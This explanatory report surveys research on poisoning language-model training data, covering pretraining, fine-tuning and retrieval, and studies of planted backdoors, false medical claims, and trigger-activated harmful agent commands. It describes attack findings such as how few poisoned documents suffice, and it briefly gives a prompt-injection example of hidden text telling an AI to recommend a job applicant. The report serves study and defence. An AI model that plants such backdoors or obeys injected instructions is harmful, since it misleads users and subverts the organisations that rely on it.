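# Data poisoning of AI training data and what human review can catch

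## What is data poisoning, and where does data enter an AI system?

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data an AI system learns from, to make the system give wrong or harmful outputs, usually while it seems to work normally. The attacker adds or alters some of the training examples, and the system learns the fault when the developer trains it, so the attacker needs no access to the finished system. Researchers first studied such attacks on email spam filters, about twenty years ago. Today most of the concern is about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because developers train them largely on text from the open web, where almost anybody can publish.

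### How a language model learns

A language model is a mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token that might come next. (A token is the unit of text the model works in, on average about three quarters of an English word.) In a modern model, the probabilities depend on billions of numbers called parameters. These parameters start out random, and training adjusts them until the predictions are good.

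When an untrained model processes the training sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra", it might give "Canberra" (treated here as a single token) a probability of one in 100,000 based on the words before it. The training software computes a penalty, called the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Here the loss is about 11.5. The software then calculates which way to change each parameter to lower the loss, and moves each one a very small step in that direction. Once the probability reaches 0.9, the loss is about 0.1 and there is little left to correct. Over trillions of tokens, this procedure gives the model its grammar, facts and manner of arguing.

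This arithmetic does not depend on whether the sentence is true. If the text had read "Sydney", the same steps would have raised the probability of "Sydney". The parameters also do not record which document had which effect, since every document changes the same set of numbers.

### Where the data comes in

Developers tend to publish how much data they used but little about what was in it. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked 27 releases of models whose parameters anyone can download. They found that 23 met their standard for reporting the size of the data, but none met it for the mix of subject domains. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is an exception to this tendency, since the institute released the data for every training stage. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe those stages in enough detail to follow a document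 through them.

**Pretraining** is the first and by far the largest stage. Olmo 3's pretraining used 5.93 trillion tokens from 3.87 billion documents. About 76% of the tokens came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and most of the rest from academic PDFs and computer code. The larger of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, was trained on 33 trillion tokens. Millions of strangers write the web pages, and the developer decides which to keep, a job known as curation. Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion web documents. Automatic filters for spam, length, repetition and language cut these to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. A program then scored the remaining documents for quality. The best-scoring text could enter the final mix up to seven times, so a false page that looks like good writing might count for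 more than an accurate page of ordinary quality.

Olmo 3 then went through a shorter stage, midtraining, on 100 billion tokens that the team chose to improve mathematics, coding and question answering. Much of this text was synthetic, meaning that another model wrote it. One portion, of 5.9 billion tokens, consists of multiple-choice questions that an OpenAI model wrote from Reddit discussions. A false Reddit comment could therefore reach Olmo 3 a second time, as a quiz question with a marked answer.

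**Post-training** turns a model that continues text into one that follows instructions, usually in several steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example questions with good answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own attempts, and the software rewards those that pass some check. Post-training uses much less data than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts Olmo 3's post-training at 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of its pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning for the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model used about 2.25 million examples.

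It is unclear how much outsiders can influence post-training data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) assumes that people who only publish on the web cannot influence any stage after pretraining. But *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that organisations typically collect instruction data from crowdworkers and open-source communities, and have trouble vetting it. Olmo 3 is an intermediate case. Roughly 76,000 of its supervised examples start from questions that real users had put to a chatbot, but the team had another model, DeepSeek R1, write the answers. An outsider could have shaped some of the questions, but would have found it much harder to influence the answers.

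**An organisation's own fine-tuning** is an optional next stage. A user organisation, meaning one that relies on a model it did not build, may train that model further on its own letters, reports or support tickets. For a sense of scale, the public datasets in *AlphaToken* (2026) contain 75,000 programming instructions, 200,000 conversations and 63,600 preference pairs, though an in-house set can be far smaller. The organisation chooses every item and could in principle read a good part of them, which it cannot do at any earlier stage. It loses some of that advantage if it adds a dataset compiled by strangers.

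Unlike all of these, **retrieval** leaves the model's parameters unchanged. When a question arrives, the system searches a store of documents, called an index, and gives the model the most relevant passages along with the question. A passage affects only the answers for which the system fetches it. The organisation controls the index if it is a few hundred files from a staff handbook, but if it is the whole web, reached through a search engine, anyone who can get a page to rank well can influence the answer.

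### Taking a bad item out again

Someone can delete a false document from a retrieval index, and the system can no longer fetch it once the index has updated. Undoing the effect of bad items in an organisation's own fine-tuning data takes more work, because the organisation has to discard the tuned version, go back to the supplier's model and repeat the training without them.

Data is very hard to remove once a model has been pretrained on it. Deleting a document from the dataset doesn't change a model that has already learned from it. The only certain remedy is to train again, and no developer is likely to bear that expense over one false page. Ettinger and colleagues report that training the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model cost about $2.75 million and took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 specialised processors, with 47 of those days spent on pretraining and the two stages that followed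 it. Olmo 3 is a modest model. The computation in training grows roughly with the number of parameters used for each token multiplied by the number of tokens, and by that rule pretraining DeepSeek's larger model took about nine times as much.

A developer can instead train the model a little more on correct text. This may fix a simple factual mistake, but it isn't guaranteed to work. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* cites earlier experiments in which behaviour planted during pretraining survived both supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Every remedy also requires someone to have noticed the fault and traced it to its source.

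### Poisoning, error and injection

Researchers use the word "poisoning" inconsistently. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) applies it to any attack on a model's training or fine-tuning, and distinguishes two kinds. In data poisoning, the attacker changes only the data, and the victim trains on it in the usual way. In model poisoning, the attacker also tampers with the training procedure and passes on a finished, corrupted model. This report covers only data poisoning.

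Intent separates it from ordinary bad data. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, list noisy and biased data among the causes of confident false answers, and class such answers mainly as a reliability problem, because no attacker is involved. The distinction is sound, but it is invisible from the outside. Suppose that the highest safe daily dose of some imaginary drug is 40 mg, and a chatbot tells a nurse that it is 80 mg. Several histories could lie behind this:

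- A pharmacy website mistyped the figure, and dozens of other sites copied it.
- The limit really was 80 mg until the regulator halved it, and most pages on the drug are older than the change.
- Most of what people have written about the drug comes from its sellers, who prefer the higher figure.
- Somebody who wished to cause harm published pages with the wrong dose.

In each case training raised the probability of "80" after much the same words. The nurse gets the same sentence, in the same assured tone, and nothing in it points to one history over another. Stale data in particular needs no villain. The copy of Wikipedia in Olmo 3's training data dates from March 2023, although the team released the model in late 2025, so any article that editors corrected in between went in uncorrected. (Wikipedia was a tiny share of the whole, and the web pages ran to the end of 2024.)

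The cause hardly matters to the nurse, but it matters a good deal to whoever guards the data, because an attacker can alter bad data to get past a filter, which doesn't happen with a typing error.

Prompt injection differs from data poisoning in that the attacker hides an instruction in a document the model processes while answering. For example, a job applicant might add a line in white type telling any AI system to recommend the candidate. A model summarising applications might follow it, because the model receives its instructions and the applications as one stream of text. The attack doesn't change the model's parameters, and its effect normally ends when the document is gone. A false statement in a retrieval index, with no instruction in it, doesn't change the parameters either. Security writers often call that poisoning too, but it is very different in practice from poisoning training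 data, because the owner of the index can delete the document.

### What attackers aim for

Some attackers just want to make the system worse, which is called *general degradation*. For example, a vandal might flood a volunteer translation site with scrambled Welsh sentences. A model trained on the site would then translate all Welsh badly. Ordinary testing tends to reveal this kind of damage.

A *backdoor* is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, which may be a word, a string of characters or a situation. An invoice-checking model might work perfectly except that it approves any invoice containing the phrase "harbour schedule nine". Early experiments on language models used odd strings such as "cf" as triggers. Fendley and colleagues also describe triggers that a search for a fixed string would miss, such as a particular sentence structure. The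 attacker wants the model to perform as well as a clean one on everything else, so a tester who does not know the trigger will probably see nothing wrong.

In *belief manipulation*, the model favours a false or slanted claim whenever the subject comes up, without needing a trigger. For example, a manufacturer might seed the web with articles calling its pipe sealant safe for drinking water when it is not, and the model would then repeat this to every plumber who asks. Usage of the term is not quite settled, and *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) applies it to models that forget facts when a trigger is present. Without a trigger, anyone who asks about the sealant can see the false claim, but only someone who already knows the sealant is unsafe will recognise it as false.

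### From spam filters to the web

The early targets were spam filters that learned from each user's mail which words suggest spam. Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004), in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, added common English words to spam messages so that a filter trained on them would treat everyday words as signs of spam. The share of messages marked as spam that were spam fell from 84.7% to 67.1%. They doubted that the attack would work outside the laboratory, because the biggest spammers would all have had to cooperate. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, reviewed this and similar attacks and judged the threat real, but either impractical or possible to defeat. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, made a popular filter useless by controlling 1% of its training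 messages. That figure somewhat understates the amount of poison, because each message could contain a whole dictionary. At 2% of the messages, the poison already held more than six times as many tokens as all the genuine mail, so a poison rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts documents or tokens.

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, attacked a more general method, which sorts examples into two classes by fitting a boundary between them. They trained it to tell pairs of handwritten digits apart. In the runs they show, adding one carefully built image to a training set of 100 raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Their attacker knew the training data and the learning algorithm, which they admit is generally unrealistic. Backdoors followed in 2017, when researchers put digital stickers on pictures of stop signs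 and taught an image classifier to misread any sign that had one. To poison a spam filter, an attacker had to get messages into a particular mailbox, but language models are trained on the web, so a single public page may end up in the training data of many models. The attacker may not need many pages either. In the experiments of *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes.

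## How does bad training data lead to answers that look right and are wrong?

A language model learns false claims the same way it learns true ones, and it learns how to write from all of its training text. An answer based on poisoned data therefore states a wrong fact in competent prose. For example, the highest safe daily dose of the imaginary drug from the previous section is 40 mg. A model that has learned "80" can give the wrong dose but still correctly describe what the drug treats, list its side effects and advise the nurse to check for interactions.

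### Why the error sounds confident

A model writes "possibly" or "some doctors believe" where similar training text contained such words. Someone who plants a false claim normally states it as plain fact, so training on that text makes the model more likely to state the claim the same way.

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, tested whether false text makes a model unsure or simply wrong. They took models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and trained them further on statements about 52 items of general knowledge, such as the capital of France. When 10% of the statements were false, the models favoured the false answer in 5–9% of cases. At 50% the figure was 27–33%, and at 90% or more it was above 55%. The share of ambiguous answers, which matched neither version, mostly stayed between 25% and 35%. So the false answers mainly replaced correct ones, and the models did not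 become noticeably more hesitant. (These percentages are shares of a small update that dealt only with the test facts, and are not comparable with poison rates for a whole training set.)

### How much contrary text there is

A simple calculation shows why coverage matters. Suppose that *F* training pages complete the sentence about the drug's dose with "80" and *T* pages complete it with "40". If the model gives "80" the probability *p* and "40" the rest, its total loss on those pages is

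−*F* ln *p* − *T* ln(1 − *p*)

which is lowest when *p* = *F* / (*F* + *T*). Twenty planted pages against 200,000 correct ones give "80" a probability of about 0.0001. Against 30 correct pages they give it 0.4, and against 10 they give it two thirds. A system that always picks the most probable token would then answer "80" every time.

Real models draw on related text as well as counting. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, studied this by planting 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. For each one, they trained the model on 40,000 invented documents that supported it, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. One false claim was that cooks usually bake cakes at 450°F (the true figure is 350°F). Plausible falsehoods like this mostly carried over into related tasks, which for the cake claim included writing software for a smart oven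 and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The model often kept asserting such claims through four rounds of argument with another model, and telling it that its recent training had included something false made little difference.

Flagrant falsehoods took hold less firmly. A model that had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but identified it as false when the team asked it to criticise a passage containing it. This is probably because so much of the other training data, such as material on orbits, fits only the true law. Plausible errors therefore take hold best, and readers are also least likely to notice them. But the team used 40,000 documents on a single fact, far more than most attackers would publish.

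Churina and colleagues found that extra training shifted common, concrete facts more than specialised ones, so thin coverage can't be the whole explanation either. Their extra training contained only statements about the test facts, without the large amount of correct text that usually accompanies well-known facts. That might explain why familiarity gave no protection, but not why the specialised facts shifted less.

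### The medical study

The best-known experiment on plausible errors is in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), by Alber, Yang and colleagues at New York University. They used The Pile, a public dataset of web pages, books, legal opinions, computer code and medical papers. According to the technology site TechSpot, they chose 20 topics each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. These 60 topics appear in The Pile more than 14 million times, in about 4.5% of its documents.

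For each field, GPT-3.5 generated 50,000 false articles for under $100. The attack covered ten topics in each field, with 5,000 articles per topic, and left another ten as controls. The articles imitated medical research but contradicted accepted practice. NYU Langone, the team's hospital system, gives the example of an invented study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthetic.

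The team then trained seven models of 1.3 billion parameters from scratch, each on 31.4 billion tokens. One was trained on clean data. For the other six, false articles about one field made up 0.5% or 1% of the training tokens. The study's supplement gives these as shares of all the training text, though TechSpot describes them as shares of the text on a topic. The articles averaged 600 tokens, so at the higher rate a model must have seen each one about ten times. The team also trained models of 4 billion parameters on 104.7 billion tokens. It did not poison GPT-4 or Llama 2, although NYU Langone's summary suggests it did.

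To measure harm, the team had the models continue short openings, such as the name of a condition followed by "treatment" or "risks". Reviewers then read hundreds of the resulting passages and marked the harmful ones. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) describes this as blinded clinical review, meaning the reviewers did not know which model had written a passage.

TechSpot reports that models poisoned at rates of 0.5% and 1% produced more misinformation about the attacked topics. They also produced more harmful text on medical topics that the false articles did not cover, perhaps because they had learned a general way of writing about medicine from so many similar articles. The team then tried lower poisoning rates, using false articles about vaccines. Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs* reports that over 10% of answers contained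 wrong information at a rate of 0.01%, and that over 7% were harmful at 0.001%.

The study became famous for the last of these rates, 0.001%, or one million tokens out of 100 billion. Tangermann, in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation*, quotes the paper's account that the million tokens came from 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate and led to "a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content". The figures are consistent. They imply 500 tokens per article, a little below the average for the earlier ones, and 100 billion tokens is about the length of the training run for the 4-billion-parameter models. According to the supplement, 0.001% is the lowest rate at which the team found a significant increase in harm.

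The 4.8% is almost certainly a difference in percentage points, though the quoted wording could also mean a proportional rise. Establishing a proportional rise of that size, say from 7.0% to 7.3%, would take tens of thousands of passages. Carew, a physician who summarised the study, gives a P value of 0.038, which means that if the poison had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 26 experiments. This is modest evidence on its own, but the results at higher rates make it more believable.

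Three common remedies did not significantly reduce the harm. The researchers told a poisoned model to keep to evidence-based medicine, gave it relevant abstracts from a store of 23 million, and fine-tuned a more heavily poisoned model on 16,407 medical questions and answers. But these models had never learned to follow instructions, so they may have been unable to use the advice or the abstracts. They were also small, and Olmo 3, itself a modest model, was pretrained on about 57 times as many tokens as the larger ones in the study. The study shows that a little false text can affect a small model before post-training, but it doesn't show how a commercial chatbot would respond to the same share of false text.

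### Why standard medical tests missed it

The poisoned models scored about as well as the clean ones on five medical benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. One of them, MedQA, has 1,273 questions in the style of medical licensing exams. If 20 of these depended on the poisoned claims and poisoning made the model get all 20 wrong, its score would fall by 1.6 percentage points, about the difference that chance could produce between two equally good models. The real fall would probably be smaller, because a model of this size is likely to get many of those questions wrong even without poisoning.

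Results can also depend on the format of the test. Most benchmarks check which of a few fixed answers the model assigns the highest probability, whereas Alber's reviewers read the models' free-form answers. When Tian and Rizoiu trained models on false statements about capital cities, some models scored the true capital above the false one but still named the false one when writing their own sentences.

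Larger models can pass such tests as well. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on answers that discouraged vaccination. The poisoned version recommended vaccines for 20% of patients, compared with 99.5% for a version fine-tuned on sound answers. On the MedQA exam, the poisoned version scored 78.9% and the sound one 81.9%. The gap on another exam, MedMCQA, was 3.7 points, more than chance would easily explain, so the exams did detect some difference. But someone who had only the poisoned version would see a respectable score and no reason to worry. The attack also needed a lot of bad data, since every example used to fine-tune the poisoned version was bad and smaller shares had weaker effects.

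To tell the models apart, a benchmark would need open-ended questions about the poisoned subject, and someone who knows the right answers to mark the responses. If poisoning raised the share of harmful answers from 2% to 7%, a tester would need roughly 200 answers on that subject from each model to detect the change reliably. A tester who doesn't know which subject the attacker chose would have to repeat this for every subject that matters.

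A model trained on false data should be compared with a clean model that had otherwise identical training. In one of Tian and Rizoiu's experiments, a model trained on false capitals lost 4.4 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but a model trained on the true capitals lost only 0.3 points less. Almost all of the drop therefore came from the extra training rather than the falsehoods. An organisation that uses a model will rarely have a clean version for comparison, so it could mistake such a drop for a sign of false training data.

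Even a direct question about the poisoned fact can fail to reveal the problem. Tian and Rizoiu also trained models on Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, which stated that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people, but had charged only 24 of them over fires they alleged were deliberate. When the team asked for summaries and briefings about the fires, models trained on the posts mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 for models trained on neutral text. Only seven of the 15 gave the figure 183, so a checker searching for that number would have missed the other eight false accounts.

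False training can also corrupt decisions that rely on a model's answers, even when the model still favors the truth on a direct test. Tian and Rizoiu had a fixed program choose a country's capital from eight cards, using only a model's yes-or-no answers about groups of cities. In one small model, false training changed 63 choices from the true capital to the false one planted in the training data. In 26 of these cases, the model still preferred the true capital when tested directly. A benchmark would therefore have to include the kind of work the model will do, such as drafting a briefing or choosing a treatment, as well as questions of fact.

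### Changing one task and leaving the rest alone

Poisoning can also be confined to one kind of task. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) studied the supervised fine-tuning that an organisation might do with a dataset from a public repository. They added ten poisoned examples to 1,000 harmless ones covering 20 tasks. In the main experiment, the poisoned examples asked for a poem on a given title, and the answers included a year, an animal, a place or a person's name that the attacker had chosen. Any request for a poem could set off the behaviour, without a special word or phrase.

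The team fine-tuned 12 open models from five families, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, and tried 16 versions of the attack on each. On average, the chosen content appeared in 38.8% of the poems. With the version that worked best on each model, it appeared in more than 70% of the poems from 11 of the 12 models, including 91.5% for Qwen-3-8B. Mistral-7B was the least affected, at 57.1%. In general, larger models were no safer than smaller ones.

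On other tasks, the content appeared in only 0.47% of answers on average, though the figure was above 1% for two of the models. Scores on three standard benchmarks changed by an average of one percentage point. Someone who checked the models on summaries, translations and general knowledge would have found almost nothing wrong.

The models generalized from the examples. In one version, the ten poisoned poems contained seven different years from a longer list. The models then used an average of 39 years from the list, and 82% of the years in their output had not appeared in the poisoned examples. They had learned something closer to a rule ("put a year of this kind in a poem") than a phrase. A reviewer who searched the answers for the exact content of known bad examples would miss most of the effect. With people's names, however, the models mostly repeated the two or three they had seen, and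 the success rate was 12.7% even when each example contained five names.

The headline figures depend heavily on the set-up. Average success fell to 22.0% and 12.3% on two story-writing tasks, and success also fell as the poems got longer. Most of the experiments used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. When the team adjusted all the parameters instead, average success was 4.7%, compared with 43.1% for LoRA.

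The design is also limited because none of the 1,000 harmless examples asked for a poem, so the ten poisoned examples were the only poetry in the fine-tuning data. The attack would probably be harder if an organisation's dataset already contained hundreds of ordinary poems. A poem that mentions Guatemala also isn't wrong. *PoisonForge* shows that an attacker can place content in one kind of answer, but it does not test whether the model will defend a false claim or whether a reader will believe it.

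### Poison or ordinary error?

None of these experiments poisoned the pretraining of a frontier model, and in all of them the researchers knew what they had planted. An ordinary user who gets a wrong answer doesn't know what, if anything, was planted, and clean models make mistakes too. In the vaccine experiment, over 7% of the poisoned model's answers were harmful, and the reported increase was 4.8 percentage points. If both figures come from the same comparison, roughly a third of the harmful answers would have appeared without any poison.

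The bushfire experiment gives a clearer example. Tian and Rizoiu asked their models how many people police had charged over deliberately lit fires, and used the replies to decide whether the number exceeded 50 and whether it exceeded 100. Models trained on the false posts led to the wrong decision in 86 of 96 cases, compared with 68 for models trained on neutral text. The models trained on neutral text often gave the figure as 133, though they had not seen the posts, and some of the models trained on the posts gave the same figure.

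## How much bad data does it take to change a model?

An attack looks much harder if it needs a fixed share of the training data than if it needs a fixed number of documents. If a backdoor needs 0.1% of the training tokens and each poisoned web page holds 1,680 tokens, the attacker needs about 155,000 pages for a training set of 260 billion tokens, and about 3.5 million for the 5.93 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's pretraining. The number rises as developers collect more text. But if 250 pages are enough for a training set of any size, collecting more text gives the developer no protection.

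Early work on pretraining measured poison as a share of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2025, first posted in October 2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues tested four attacks that poisoned 0.1% of a pretraining set. Three still had a measurable effect after post-training. One of these made the model write gibberish when a trigger appeared, and it persisted even at a rate of 0.001%. Another changed which claims the model favoured, without a trigger. The attack that failed tried to make the model comply with harmful requests. The team trained models of every size on the same amount of text, whereas developers normally give larger models more. The experiments therefore couldn't show whether the share or the number of poisoned documents mattered.

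### A fixed number of documents

Alexandra Souly and colleagues tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, in sizes of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. At every size, they trained models on about 20 tokens per parameter, which earlier research had found to be an efficient use of computing power, so the largest models trained on 260 billion tokens. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the usual ratio, and these extra runs make up half of the 72 models. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in each training set, and ran every combination three times.

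Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, says the team chose this harmless behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining. Many other backdoors only show up reliably after fine-tuning.

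The team measured success by perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. The team had each model continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed on every model. With 250, it worked at every size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the usual training set for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The smaller share did not make the largest models harder to poison. Anthropic's graphs show the gibberish starting after a model had seen roughly 100 to 250 poisoned documents, and the larger models needed slightly fewer than the smallest.

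### Why clean text barely dilutes a backdoor

The formula *F* / (*F* + *T*) from the previous section suggests a reason. It counts only pages that complete the same sentence, whether falsely (*F*) or correctly (*T*). Clean text almost never contains a rare trigger, so it can't teach the model what normally comes after one, and adding another 100 billion tokens about football and tax law leaves *T* close to zero. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset any dilution that does occur.

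They found the same pattern with a different behaviour. They took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and trained it further on text that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. But training software processes examples in batches and updates the parameters once per batch, and when the team packed many poisoned examples into each batch, the attack needed more of them in total. They suspect that success depends on how many separate updates contain poison.

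Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The team trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how well the backdoor worked. An organisation that adds a suspect dataset to its own fine-tuning data therefore can't count on its clean examples to counteract any poisoned ones.

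The number of documents is still a rough measure, because documents vary in length. Anthropic notes that an attacker who could be sure of getting a single page into the training data could make that page longer. Counting tokens too is therefore useful when comparing experiments.

### What survives post-training

A backdoor in a partly trained model is dangerous only if it is still there when people use the model. Souly and colleagues did not test whether theirs survived post-training, but they found that further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

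*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, by Xinyan Hu and colleagues, traces the effect of poisoned pretraining data through to a finished agent, a model whose output a program carries out as commands on a computer. The team trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of web text. They then gave each one supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, all on clean data. The poison was meant to make the agent issue a fixed harmful command when it met a trigger. One trigger was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was a file path containing a particular company's name, which could easily appear in an ordinary request from that company's staff.

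The main results count an attack as successful on a given request if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts. Hu and colleagues justify this by arguing that an agent in use meets a trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. But the measure makes rare behaviour look common. An agent with a 2% chance of issuing the command on each attempt would score 48%. The table gives both measures for the file-path trigger at a poison rate of 0.1%, after all post-training.

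| Parameters | At least one success in 32 attempts | Range over three training runs | Success on a single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% | 50.9% |

Success rose with model size on both measures. All three models were trained on the same text and the same poison, so the difference comes from the models. The rare string worked much less well, with success rates of 10.5% in 32 attempts and 1.8% in a single attempt for the largest model.

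Clean post-training did almost nothing to remove the backdoor. For the largest model with the file-path trigger, the 32-attempt figure was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% at the end. It was only 30.2% right after pretraining, because the model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests and gives commands. Post-training taught it that format, which also made it able to act on the poison. The backdoor worked equally well on file paths that had never appeared in the poisoned documents, so the model had learned a general pattern.

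Ordinary testing would have missed the poisoning. On five standard benchmarks, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%. In a separate test of 300 ordinary requests for commands, the finished agents never issued the harmful command.

The result at the lowest poison rate is weaker than it sounds. The paper's abstract says the attack still had some success at 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents. This comes from a single training run with the rare string, in which the agent issued the command at least once for 1.4% of about 1,000 requests. The rate for single attempts was 0.07%. In the run with 20 times as many poisoned documents, the attack did slightly worse than the 1.4%, at 0.8%, so the team attributes the difference to chance.

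The attack failed on all three sizes of model with 250 documents, the number that was enough for gibberish. But these documents were only about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them come to 50,000 tokens, compared with 420,000 in the gibberish experiment. Matching that amount takes roughly 2,100 of the shorter documents. The attack with 2,500 documents therefore used slightly more poison than it took to make a 13-billion-parameter model write gibberish, and the result was still weak. Getting a harmful command to survive post-training seems to take much more poison than getting an unfinished model to write gibberish.

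### Planted opinions that faded

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues found much less persistence in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026). They estimated how much text planted in web comments would reach a training set, and they also trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on poison that favoured one company over a rival. The pairs were Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. This is belief manipulation because it needs no trigger.

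For each pair, the poison was 40 short exchanges in which someone asks about the two companies and the answer praises the attacker's choice. The team then checked, on 20 new exchanges, whether the model gave a higher probability to the answer favouring that company or to the same answer with the names swapped. An unbiased model would favour the attacker's choice about 50% of the time.

Before post-training, at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the largest model favoured the attacker's company in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model, a shift of 19 points. The other sizes shifted by 18.6 to 20.7 points. The team then post-trained the models only by fine-tuning them on clean conversations and safety examples. About 40% of the shift remained in the smallest model, but less than 15% remained in the two largest. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the remaining shift was only 2.6 points,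 which could easily be chance with 20 test exchanges per pair of companies.

Graf and colleagues set their poison as a share of the training tokens, but before fine-tuning, the shift in their models' opinions followed the number of poisoned tokens more closely than the share. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so a rate of 0.1% gave the 65-million-parameter model about 2.6 million poisoned tokens, and 0.01% gave the 709-million-parameter model about 2.8 million. The shifts were similar, at 18.6 and 17.6 points, although the shares differed by a factor of ten. With a tenth as much poison in each model, the shifts were 9.5 and 11.1 points. So opinions about carmakers, like gibberish, seem to depend more on the amount of poison than on its share, perhaps because ordinary web pages seldom compare the two companies so directly. This may not hold for a subject on which thousands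 of pages state the correct answer.

### Why one kind of poison lasted and the other did not

The type of behaviour may partly explain which attacks survive post-training. Clean post-training examples almost never contain a trigger, so training on them does little to change how the model responds to one. A slanted opinion is more exposed because it affects ordinary questions, which post-training teaches the model to answer in a new way. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the one attack in Zhang and colleagues' experiments that changed the model's claims without a trigger did survive post-training at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. They describe the surviving effects as measurable, which could still mean small.

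How the poison is written probably matters more. Hu and colleagues compared sample conversations, in which an assistant meets the trigger and gives the harmful command, with ordinary prose, such as a technical note or a forum answer, that states the link between trigger and command as a fact. With the file-path trigger and the largest model, the prose version succeeded on 92.7% of requests in 32 attempts, compared with 3.2% for the sample conversations. The team suggests that conversations teach a habit of responding, which later training on clean conversations overwrites, while prose teaches something more like knowledge, which clean examples don't contradict.

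The poison about companies was closer to the weaker version. Graf and colleagues wrote it as questions with answers, even in a variant without labels such as "User" and "Assistant". It was also very repetitive. If an exchange was about 60 tokens long, the largest model saw each of the 40 exchanges roughly 20,000 times at the 0.1% rate. In the agent experiment, the same rate corresponds to about 500,000 documents, which the team varied by topic and style. Slocum and colleagues, whose false claims about cake baking persisted when the model was challenged, also used tens of thousands of different documents for each claim. But their model had already been through post-training, so their result doesn't show that such claims would survive post-training.

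The measure of success explains less of the difference. Switching from 32 attempts to one cuts the 4-billion-parameter agent's score from 92.7% to 50.9%, but the attack is still very effective. The test of company preferences may also understate what remained. It compares the probabilities of two fixed answers, and Tian and Rizoiu found that a model can pass such a test and still write the false claim in its own words. The test also didn't involve asking the fine-tuned models for car-buying advice 32 times, the number of attempts used with the agent.

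The effect of model size is the hardest part to reconcile, because larger models kept more of the harmful command but less of the slanted opinion. Souly and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Evan Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors were also more likely to persist in larger models, although those backdoors didn't come from pretraining. Larger models may be better at learning from both pretraining and post-training. They would then keep a rare association that post-training doesn't address, and more fully adopt the new way of answering. Testing this would require planting an opinion through varied prose, with no trigger, and following it through full post-training in models of several sizes.

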